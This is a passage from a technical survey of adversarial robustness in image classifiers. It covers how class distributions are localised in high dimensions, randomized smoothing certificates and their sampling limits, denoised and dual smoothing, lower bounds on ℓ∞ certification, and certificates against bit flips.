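Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, under which most of each class's inputs lie in a small set of its own and few lie within 2r of another class's set. A classifier can then label everything within r of a set with that set's class, and it fails only on the few inputs that lie outside their own set or within 2r of another.

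One of their examples is on the sphere, where concentration is strongest. The first class lies in a cap of angular radius 0.1 and is concentrated near the cap's centre, with distance from the centre uniform between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.2 from the centre is at least 0.1 away from every point of the first class, and in high dimensions almost no point of the second class is near it. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply, because the first class's density is unbounded.

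Pal and colleagues prove only that such classifiers exist. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) studied whether ordinary training finds them, using realistic images whose distribution they knew exactly. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, each with little variance in most directions, to photographs of faces or to handwritten digits, and drew new images from it. For any such image they could compute the more probable class, which is the Bayes-optimal answer that no classifier can improve on.

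Even the optimal classifier can be fragile. Suppose that in some direction one class has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other has 1. A point only 0.03 from the first class's centre in that direction is more likely to belong to the second. But if all the components are equally thin, the boundary runs midway between the classes, and an adversary has to cover half the gap. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions. When the task was to tell male from female faces, the average change that fooled the optimal classifier had ℓ2 length 0.9 in an asymmetric version of the data and 3.3 in a symmetric one. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible.

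Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks on 15 symmetric datasets. In all 15 the networks were accurate but fragile, and neither larger networks nor up to a million training images helped. On the task of recognising smiles, the average successful changes were:

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2.23 |
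| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The curved support vector machine learned from the same images, so neither the dimension nor a shortage of data made fragility unavoidable. However, the symmetry was imposed by hand, and these slightly blurred images are simpler than photographs. In real data, asymmetries between classes could still cause part of the fragility.

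### Higher resolution: smaller classes, easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested localisation directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) by shrinking the same images to several resolutions. They used images of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, images of food dishes in 30 classes, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to trace to one of ten generators.

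To estimate a class's volume, they enclosed its images in a box aligned with the directions in which the images vary. The full cube has sides of length 1. Their volumes correspond to these average side lengths (geometric means):

| | 32×32 pixels | 96×96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds: one class | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Seeds: all images | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Food: one class | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Food: all images | 0.52 | 0.16 |
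| AI generators: one class | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AI generators: all images | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Even with a constant side length below 1, the volume would shrink exponentially with the dimension, and here the sides also shrink as the dimension grows. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee for volumes this small. For a typical class of seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, it guarantees an adversarial example only within a distance of about 28, which is more than the usual distance between two random points in the cube.

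Part of the trend may come from the method. A 96 by 96 pixel image has 27,648 values, and each class had only 300 to a few thousand original pictures, which the researchers expanded to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing them. With barely more samples than dimensions, the thinnest directions look thinner than they are. If the samples were independent, this would shorten the average side by about a third at the higher resolution, much less than the four- to eightfold drop in the table. But altered copies of one picture are not independent, so the effect could be larger.

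Most of the localisation is also common to all the classes, since the box around the whole dataset is nearly as thin as the box around one class. Pal and colleagues' stronger condition also requires the classes to be far apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider impractical to check for real images.

They then trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defences, and attacked each one with the smallest changes they could find. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 23 for AI generators.

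Whether this means that attacks become easier depends on the measure, because the larger images have 39 times as many values:

| Most robust network, 64×64 → 400×400 | Seeds | Food | AI generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per value, in brightness levels out of 255 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.2 → 0.4 |
| Total ℓ2 length | 2.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

As pixels are added, an attack's change to the image becomes harder to see, but its total length grows. If the attack scaled up with the picture, the change per value would stay the same and the length would grow 6.25-fold. On data that fill the cube evenly, the concentration bound on length stays fixed as pixels are added. Real images fall between these two cases.

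The same pattern holds for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. On food pictures, they took 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this ratio tends to 1 if every label occupies at least a fixed share of the cube, but they again assume bounded densities, an assumption their own measurements contradict.

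With localisation, the proof that attacks must get easier no longer applies, but attacks still get easier per pixel. The experiments do not show why. Finer images may contain more weak cues for a network to rely on, or networks may become more sensitive as inputs are added. The largest drop was for AI generators, where the classes differ only in subtle traces. This fits the first explanation but does not establish it.

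### How much of the space does a network label "cat"?

Natural images fill almost none of the cube, but a classifier must label every point in it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the region that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%.

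They measured the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio is (Σv)²/Σv², where the v are the variances along the principal directions. It equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, the results were:

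| | Natural images of one class | Ordinary network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| Nearest-neighbour measure | about 20 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

The headline contrast between 3,060 dimensions for networks and 20 for natural images therefore combines two different measures, though the gap is very large on either one. The samples from the ordinary network look like noise to a person. The image model CLIP produced regions just as large for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

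Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every point in the cube, so a small change to any image can give it any label. They predicted that more robust networks would have regions of lower dimension and that these regions would lie farther from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. Tests on ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

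A network's confidence varies continuously with the pixels, so a small enough change in any direction keeps it above 90%. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary sense for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. The samples started as noise, and a million images of pure noise would score about 3,063, so a figure of 3,060 mainly shows that the noise hardly had to change before the network was confident. Samples that have moved less look more like noise, so the method itself partly produces the link between dimension and distance from noise.

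The 90% confidence threshold may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on real test images, whereas robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. Confidence of 90% is therefore fairly typical for an ordinary network but extreme for a robust one.

The theory also doesn't explain the size of successful attacks. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. Even the smaller value corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 length that a budget of 8/255 allows. Moderate robustness also doesn't require a low dimension, since one network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000.

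Salvatore and colleagues did not train any network specifically to shrink these regions. The correlation across the 18 networks therefore can't show whether smaller regions make a network robust, or whether adversarial training produces both.

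## Majority vote over noisy copies: randomized smoothing

Training a network on noisy images makes it somewhat harder to attack but doesn't guarantee robustness. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee by making noise part of the classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If almost all the copies receive the same label, no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the result of the vote, even if an adversary chooses the change.

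Let f be the ordinary (base) classifier, and let z be a standard Gaussian vector. For each label c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f(x + σz) = c. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest p_c(x).

The noise operator T_ρ from the theory of noise stability does the same kind of averaging. Multiplying x + σz by ρ = 1/√(1+σ²) gives ρx + √(1−ρ²)·z, which is the Gaussian noise used in Majority Is Stablest. Apart from this change of scale, p_c is T_ρ applied to the function that equals 1 where f outputs c and 0 elsewhere. The averaging removes fine detail from the decision regions. An adversarial example can lie in a tiny region close to an image where f is wrong, but few noisy copies land in that region, so it has little effect on the vote.

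### From a vote to a safe radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the vote is safe. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, A, and p_B that of the runner-up, B. Then g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

To see why, suppose an adversary moves x by δ, so that the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. All we know about f is that noise around x lands in A's region with probability p_A. Among all regions with that property, we look for the one that noise around x + δ hits least often. At any point w, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one is

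exp((δ·(w − x) − |δ|²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far w lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region for A takes the points with the lowest ratios first and stops when their probability under the old noise reaches p_A. Any other region with the same old probability swaps some of these points for points with higher ratios, which can only raise its new probability. Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson argument and use it to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

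The points with the lowest ratios form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. If p_A is above 1/2, this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the adversary moves straight towards it. After the move, A's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ). By the same argument, B's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |δ|/σ). The two bounds are equal when |δ| = R, so A remains more likely than B whenever |δ| is smaller.

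If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. At worst, moving the image by 0.5 lowers A's share of the vote to 91%, and moving it by 1 lowers it to 63%.

R is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee, because f could be the worst case. If f is a linear classifier with two labels, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Voting over noisy copies therefore adds no robustness to a linear rule such as the sign of the sum of all coordinates, which is the Gaussian counterpart of majority.

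With two labels, R equals the distance that the half-space relation predicts from the error rate in noise. This distance is a proven lower limit for the smoothed classifier but only a prediction for an ordinary network, and the prediction failed badly for the panda photograph.

The guarantee applies to g, which can be less robust than f. In the earlier example, f is right within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, the guarantee for g extends to R = 0.23, and the vote changes at a distance of about 1.4, well short of 5.71.

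Half-spaces are the most stable sets in Borell's theorem, where stability is averaged over random directions of noise. They are the worst case here because an adversary can choose the one direction to which a half-space is sensitive.

Proofs before that of Cohen and colleagues gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces the progression from methods for protecting private data, through Rényi divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions), to Cohen and colleagues' optimal result. Salman and co-authors then derived the same radius in another way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) summarizes their derivation as showing that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. Neither derivation needs hypercontractivity, low influences or any assumption about the data.

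### Why finite samples cap the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the network outputs that label. It uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. It takes 1 minus this bound as the upper limit for p_B, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). The procedure abstains if the lower bound is not above 1/2.

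If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.15, almost the ideal 1.16. With 100 copies and the same agreement rate, the radius is 0.67.

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p_A equals 1. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
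| Largest radius | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ | 4.35σ |

Using ten times as many copies raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. Certifying a much larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

Predicting only the label takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

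### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could shift a single pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. The results for different radii come from classifiers with different noise levels. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on unaltered images was 67%, but it fell to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. (The published table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2, which cannot be right because the cap is then 1.91.)

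The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which is 167 times the radius of 1.16 that a 99% vote certifies.

The formula for R does not contain the number of pixels, but R can still grow with image size because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, larger images tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels should remain recognisable at about four times the σ that an image of 56 by 56 tolerates. The radius can then also grow fourfold, as does the length of a change when the picture is enlarged from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224.

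Better base classifiers have since greatly raised certified accuracy. In 2022, Carlini and co-authors placed a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. Diffusion models train on images whose pixel values shrink as noise is added, like the inputs in the Gaussian version of the theorem, so the method first rescales the noisy image. It then picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and subtracts the predicted noise all at once. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier.

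The denoiser's mistakes remain in the image. If it predicts the noise as ẑ when the true noise is z, the classifier sees x + σ(z − ẑ). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that makes this leftover error especially confusing and trained the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) dispenses with the denoiser and trains one network to represent an image similarly at different noise levels. Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

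| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and co-authors, fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 64 | 51 | 40 | 33 | 25 | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The consistency model's results come from 500 images. The consistency model is also faster than a diffusion denoiser. With 10,000 copies, a smaller version of it certifies an image in 6 seconds, while a diffusion denoiser needs almost four minutes. Denoising in several steps takes even longer and does not always help, because each extra step adds randomness, as *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out.

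These results are also evidence that photographs are not spread evenly through the cube of possible images. If they were, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would limit certified accuracy at radius 1 to almost zero for every class except possibly one.

The main alternative to smoothing is a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs, which can certify an image with certainty in a single pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet it reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images, far below the best smoothed classifiers. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are much closer at small radii. With extra generated training images, LipNeXt reached 68.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.28, while the best smoothing method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison reached 74.9% at 0.25.

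### Choosing the noise for each image

A fixed σ forces a compromise, because weak noise cannot certify large radii and strong noise lowers accuracy at small ones. Choosing σ separately for each image could avoid this, but the proof compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, so it fails if the adversary's perturbation δ also changes σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier, which chooses σ from a short list by its own majority vote. That vote also has a certified radius, and within the smaller of the two radii neither σ nor the label can change. The two votes' probabilities of sampling failure add up, so each vote is allowed half of the total 0.1%.

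On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. On ImageNet, certified accuracy in percent was:

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual classifier stays within five points of σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5 and still certifies some images at radius 2. Neither fixed level does both. But at every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed levels beats the dual classifier, even without fine-tuning. The gains that Sun and colleagues emphasize, such as 17% at radius 1, are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varied the noise.

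### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate guarantees that the vote is stable, not that it is correct. A base classifier that labels every image a cat has p_A = 1 and an infinite certified radius. Certified accuracy also checks predictions against known labels, but for a new image only the radius is available. Of the three criteria for a successful attack, the certificate rules out a change in the prediction. If the true label changes somewhere inside the certified ball, the smoothed classifier must be wrong in part of the ball.

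In use, the classifier may receive an image that an adversary has already altered. The certificate still helps, because distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of 1 and the adversary moved it by less than 1, the majority vote gives the original image the same class.

Sampling adds two limitations. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of claiming too large a radius. An adversary can also stay inside R and push the vote so close to a tie that a procedure with a limited number of copies often abstains. If these abstentions matter, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear lead.

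The true safe radius is often larger than R, though usually not by much. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed the label of 17% of the certified images within 1.5R and 53% within 2R, so for at least half of these images no proof could have doubled the certified radius.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some noisy copies may be impossible as real inputs, or may leave the base classifier unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding these copies and applying the usual formula to the remaining votes can give a false certificate.

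Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the copies and 90% of those vote for A, so 9% of all copies are kept and vote for A. The Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast that 9% can change as the input moves, but not how fast the 90% can change, because the share of copies the filter keeps changes too.

For a one-dimensional example of this failure, let σ = 1, keep only noisy values below −1 or above 1, and label them by their sign. At the input −0.1, negative values receive 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority vote changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

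A simple remedy for any fixed filter is to keep the same votes but calculate p_A and p_B as shares of all copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, these shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. The remaining votes alone cannot guarantee a positive radius for every possible filter.

The usual formula is safe when the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For example, the range of valid pixel values is convex, although almost no noisy copy of a large image would fall entirely inside it. Clipping the values back into range is also safe, because clipping every copy in the same way only changes the base classifier. Khilji and colleagues also found actual label changes inside the radii that the incorrect calculation gave for a published confidence filter.

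### Cheaper certificates

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, estimate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the original procedure takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass. They use a separate set of images to measure how much the network tends to overestimate p_A, then subtract a fixed allowance from every prediction to get a cautious radius. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as the training used.

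This allowance is reliable on average for images from the same source as the calibration set. An image that an adversary has already altered comes from a different source, so the network might overestimate that image's vote by more than the allowance.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, extend the average guarantee to altered images. They limit how often a cheap test approves an image whose label an adversary has changed, and use the smoothing bound to account for the adversary's effect on that rate. With a limit of 5%, ImageNet images and a radius of 0.14, the results were:

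| | Passes through the network per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Cheap test, then ordinary smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.4% |

The method uses 50 of its 51 passes to choose the label and the remaining one to decide whether to approve it. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. The limit is an average, so an adversary may still succeed every time on particular images or classes.

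*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes through the network by approximating it as linear near the image and calculating how noise would spread through it. This was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But the confidence bound comes from samples of the approximation, so the certified radius can be too large if the approximation chooses the winning label more often than the real network would.

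## Smoothing against small changes to every pixel, or to a few bits

Randomized smoothing certifies a radius in ℓ2 distance, but attacks on images are usually limited in ℓ∞ distance, which lets the adversary change every pixel value slightly. In an image with d pixel values, changing every value by r gives a change of ℓ2 length r√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers all changes that alter each value by less than R/√d.

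A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The radius of 1.16 that a 99% vote certifies at σ = 0.5 then covers changes of only about 0.8/255 per value, whereas tests usually allow 4/255 or 8/255. A 99% vote can cover those budgets only with much stronger noise:

| Largest change per value | ℓ2 length, 32×32 | σ needed | ℓ2 length, 224×224 | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
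| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

At σ = 5.2, the noise in a single value is typically several times the difference between black and white.

### Would a different kind of noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other distances. They were right about ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Yang, Duan and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at ℓ1 radius 1 with uniform noise in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), compared with 40% for the best earlier method. For ℓ∞ distance, three groups showed in 2020 that no noise distribution does much better than Gaussian noise.

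Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a lower limit on the strength of the noise. Suppose that some noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r for every possible base classifier, whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than Δ in the vote. The variance of the noise, averaged over the pixel values, is then at least

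(r²d/800) · (1 − Δ)/Δ².

For a fixed r, the standard deviation must therefore grow like √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. The proof has three steps.

Shifting the noise by any change v within the adversary's budget can't alter the probability of any region by more than Δ. If it did, one could use that region and some coin tosses to build a base classifier whose winning label leads by more than Δ at one image but loses after the shift.

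Suppose that, in one dimension, shifting the noise by L changes the probability of any event by at most Δ. If we divide the line into intervals of length L, the probabilities of any two intervals differ by at most Δ. Intervals far from the centre have almost no probability, so no interval can have probability greater than Δ. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/Δ intervals, so its typical size is at least of order L/Δ when Δ is small.

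In d dimensions, the adversary can add r to some values and subtract r from the rest, a change of ℓ2 length r√d. If d is a power of two, there are d such sign patterns at right angles to each other. For four values, they are ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+. The noise has to spread by about r√d/Δ along each of them, so by Pythagoras its squared length is at least of order d · r²d/Δ². Dividing by d gives the variance per value. (For other d, more than d/2 suitable patterns exist, which is enough.)

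Blum and colleagues then remove the noisiest value and repeat the argument to show that at least 99% of the values need noise of this order. But they did not try to optimize the constant. For a budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image and a vote of 75% to 25%, the theorem requires a standard deviation of only 0.6, while Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a tighter bound for noise that is independent and identically distributed across values. Its worst-case base classifier depends only on the sum of all the values, like the Gaussian counterpart of majority. The noise mostly cancels in this sum, adding up to only about σ√d, whereas an adversary who adds r to every value moves the sum by rd. A change of order σ/√d per value is therefore enough to overturn the vote.

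The same argument covers ℓp distances, which take the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. These approach ℓ∞ distance as p grows. For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). At σ = 0.5 with a 99% vote, Kumar and colleagues' formula limits the ℓ∞ radius on a 224 by 224 image to 2.3/255, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. For uniform noise of the same strength, the limit is 0.003/255, whatever the vote. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy.

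### Must the noise hide the picture?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in large images. Whether it does depends on how much of that information is in individual pixels. Larger pictures tolerate stronger noise, as Cohen and colleagues argued, so σ = 5.2 at 224 by 224 pixels hides no more of the picture than σ = 0.75 does at 32 by 32. The task is hard because the classifier must recognise almost every noisy copy of a small picture at σ = 0.75, and higher resolution doesn't by itself make it harder.

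The theorem of Yang and colleagues is the most general of the three, since it lets the noise distribution vary from image to image. For any certificate that uses only the vote share, it limits the ℓ∞ radius to a constant times 1/√d. It assumes that any two images at distance 1 or more remain at least somewhat distinguishable after the noise, since otherwise the noise would make the classifier useless.

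They call this a very mild assumption. But in ℓ∞ distance, two images are at distance 1 if a single value differs by the full range, so the condition forbids noise that hides one pixel. A useful image classifier could easily violate it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out larger radii for classifiers that rely on broad features, though these would still have to work in very strong noise.

### Using more than the vote share

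All three results require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote share. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this is also why smoothing works with any classifier without modification. But a particular network may be much safer than the worst case.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. In one example, the noise is uniform over a ball. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves only about 0.6% of it inside its old position. The original vote provides no information about the other 99.4%, so the certificate has to assume that the classifier errs on all of it. If the errors fill only a narrow cone, the true vote hardly changes.

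They address this by also testing the base classifier with several other noise distributions during certification. Each test gives a vote share that rules out some of the possible worst cases. The smoothed classifier still uses its original noise, so its accuracy stays the same. They prove that enough of these tests bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. But the proof divides the space into small cubes, so the number of tests it uses grows exponentially with the dimension. They did not implement the method.

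They did look for evidence that existing certificates are too cautious. For nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the measured vote share rose when they slightly widened the noise. The true share cannot rise where the single-noise certificate is exact. However, if the true shares barely changed, sampling error alone would make the measured share rise about half the time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues implemented a certificate with one additional vote in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022). Their main noise distribution varies much more in length than Gaussian noise. They prove that if the base classifier never errs on Gaussian noise below a certain length, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, or 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5, regardless of the number of pixels.

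A finite sample can't confirm that a classifier never errs, and Li and colleagues found that allowing for sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with d. With the same total of 100,000 copies, the extra vote raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 2 from 13.7% to 18.7% for one training method and from 19.1% to 22.6% for another. But ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods of the time did as well or slightly better.

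Shu, Xiao and colleagues later gained up to 6.4 percentage points on ImageNet by adjusting the noise used in double sampling (*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, 2024). A similar adjustment made almost no difference with a single vote. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) achieves further gains by adding a limit on how quickly the network's output can change near the image. But it estimates this limit by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point, so the radius may be too large.

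### ℓ∞ certificates in practice

On ImageNet, the best certified accuracies of Hedayatnia and colleagues are 56% at ℓ2 radius 1.5 and 29% at radius 3. These radii correspond to ℓ∞ budgets of just under 1/255 and 2/255. A budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest they report. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 18.7% of images at radius 1.75, which is just large enough to cover a budget of 8/255. At that budget, the strongest networks without certificates resist standard attacks on about three quarters of images.

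Methods designed for ℓ∞ changes avoid the barrier by analysing the network instead of sampling votes. They too work mostly with small images or small budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 come from networks that limit how fast their outputs can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that doubling the training data for such networks adds about 5% to their certified accuracy.

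### How many bit flips can a vote certify?

For strings of bits, the natural smoothing noise flips each bit independently with probability ε. The Neyman–Pearson argument behind the Gaussian certificate works here too.

Suppose an adversary flips k chosen bits of the input x. For any noisy copy, let j be the number of those k bits on which it differs from x. Each of them differs with probability ε before the attack and 1 − ε after it, while the noise in all the other bits stays the same. The attack therefore makes any particular string

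((1 − ε)/ε)^(2j − k)

times as likely as before. In the worst case, the wrong labels occupy the strings with the largest j, up to their total share of 1 − p_A. The vote is safe if their share after the attack is still below one half.

If noise flips each bit with probability 25% and 99% of the noisy copies of x get the right label, the vote is certified against an adversary who flips five bits. Before the attack, 0.1% of copies differ from x on all five of those bits and 1.5% differ on exactly four. In the worst case, the 1% of copies with wrong labels consist of all those with five differences and 62% of those with four. After the attack, 23.7% of copies have five differences and 39.6% have four, so the share with wrong labels rises to 48.1%, which is still less than half. A sixth flip could raise it to 58.2%, which would change the result of the vote.

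The same calculation gives these certified numbers of flips for other flip rates:

| Flip rate | 99% vote | Unanimous vote of 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 13 |
| 40% | 33 | about 90 |

(The first column of results assumes that p_A is known exactly, and the second allows for sampling error at 99.9% confidence.)

The length of the string, n, does not affect these numbers. When k is large, the certified number is approximately

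k ≈ Φ⁻¹(p_A)² · ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)².

This agrees with the Gaussian certificate, since flipping k bits moves a string by an ℓ2 distance of 2√k.

On uniform random bits, the median distance to an error can grow only like √n. For 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, it is at most about 117 flips. Certifying 117 flips with a 99% vote would require flipping each bit with a probability of about 45%, which leaves a correlation of only 0.11 between the input and its noisy copies. For the certified number of flips to grow like √n on longer strings, this correlation would have to shrink like 1/n^(1/4).

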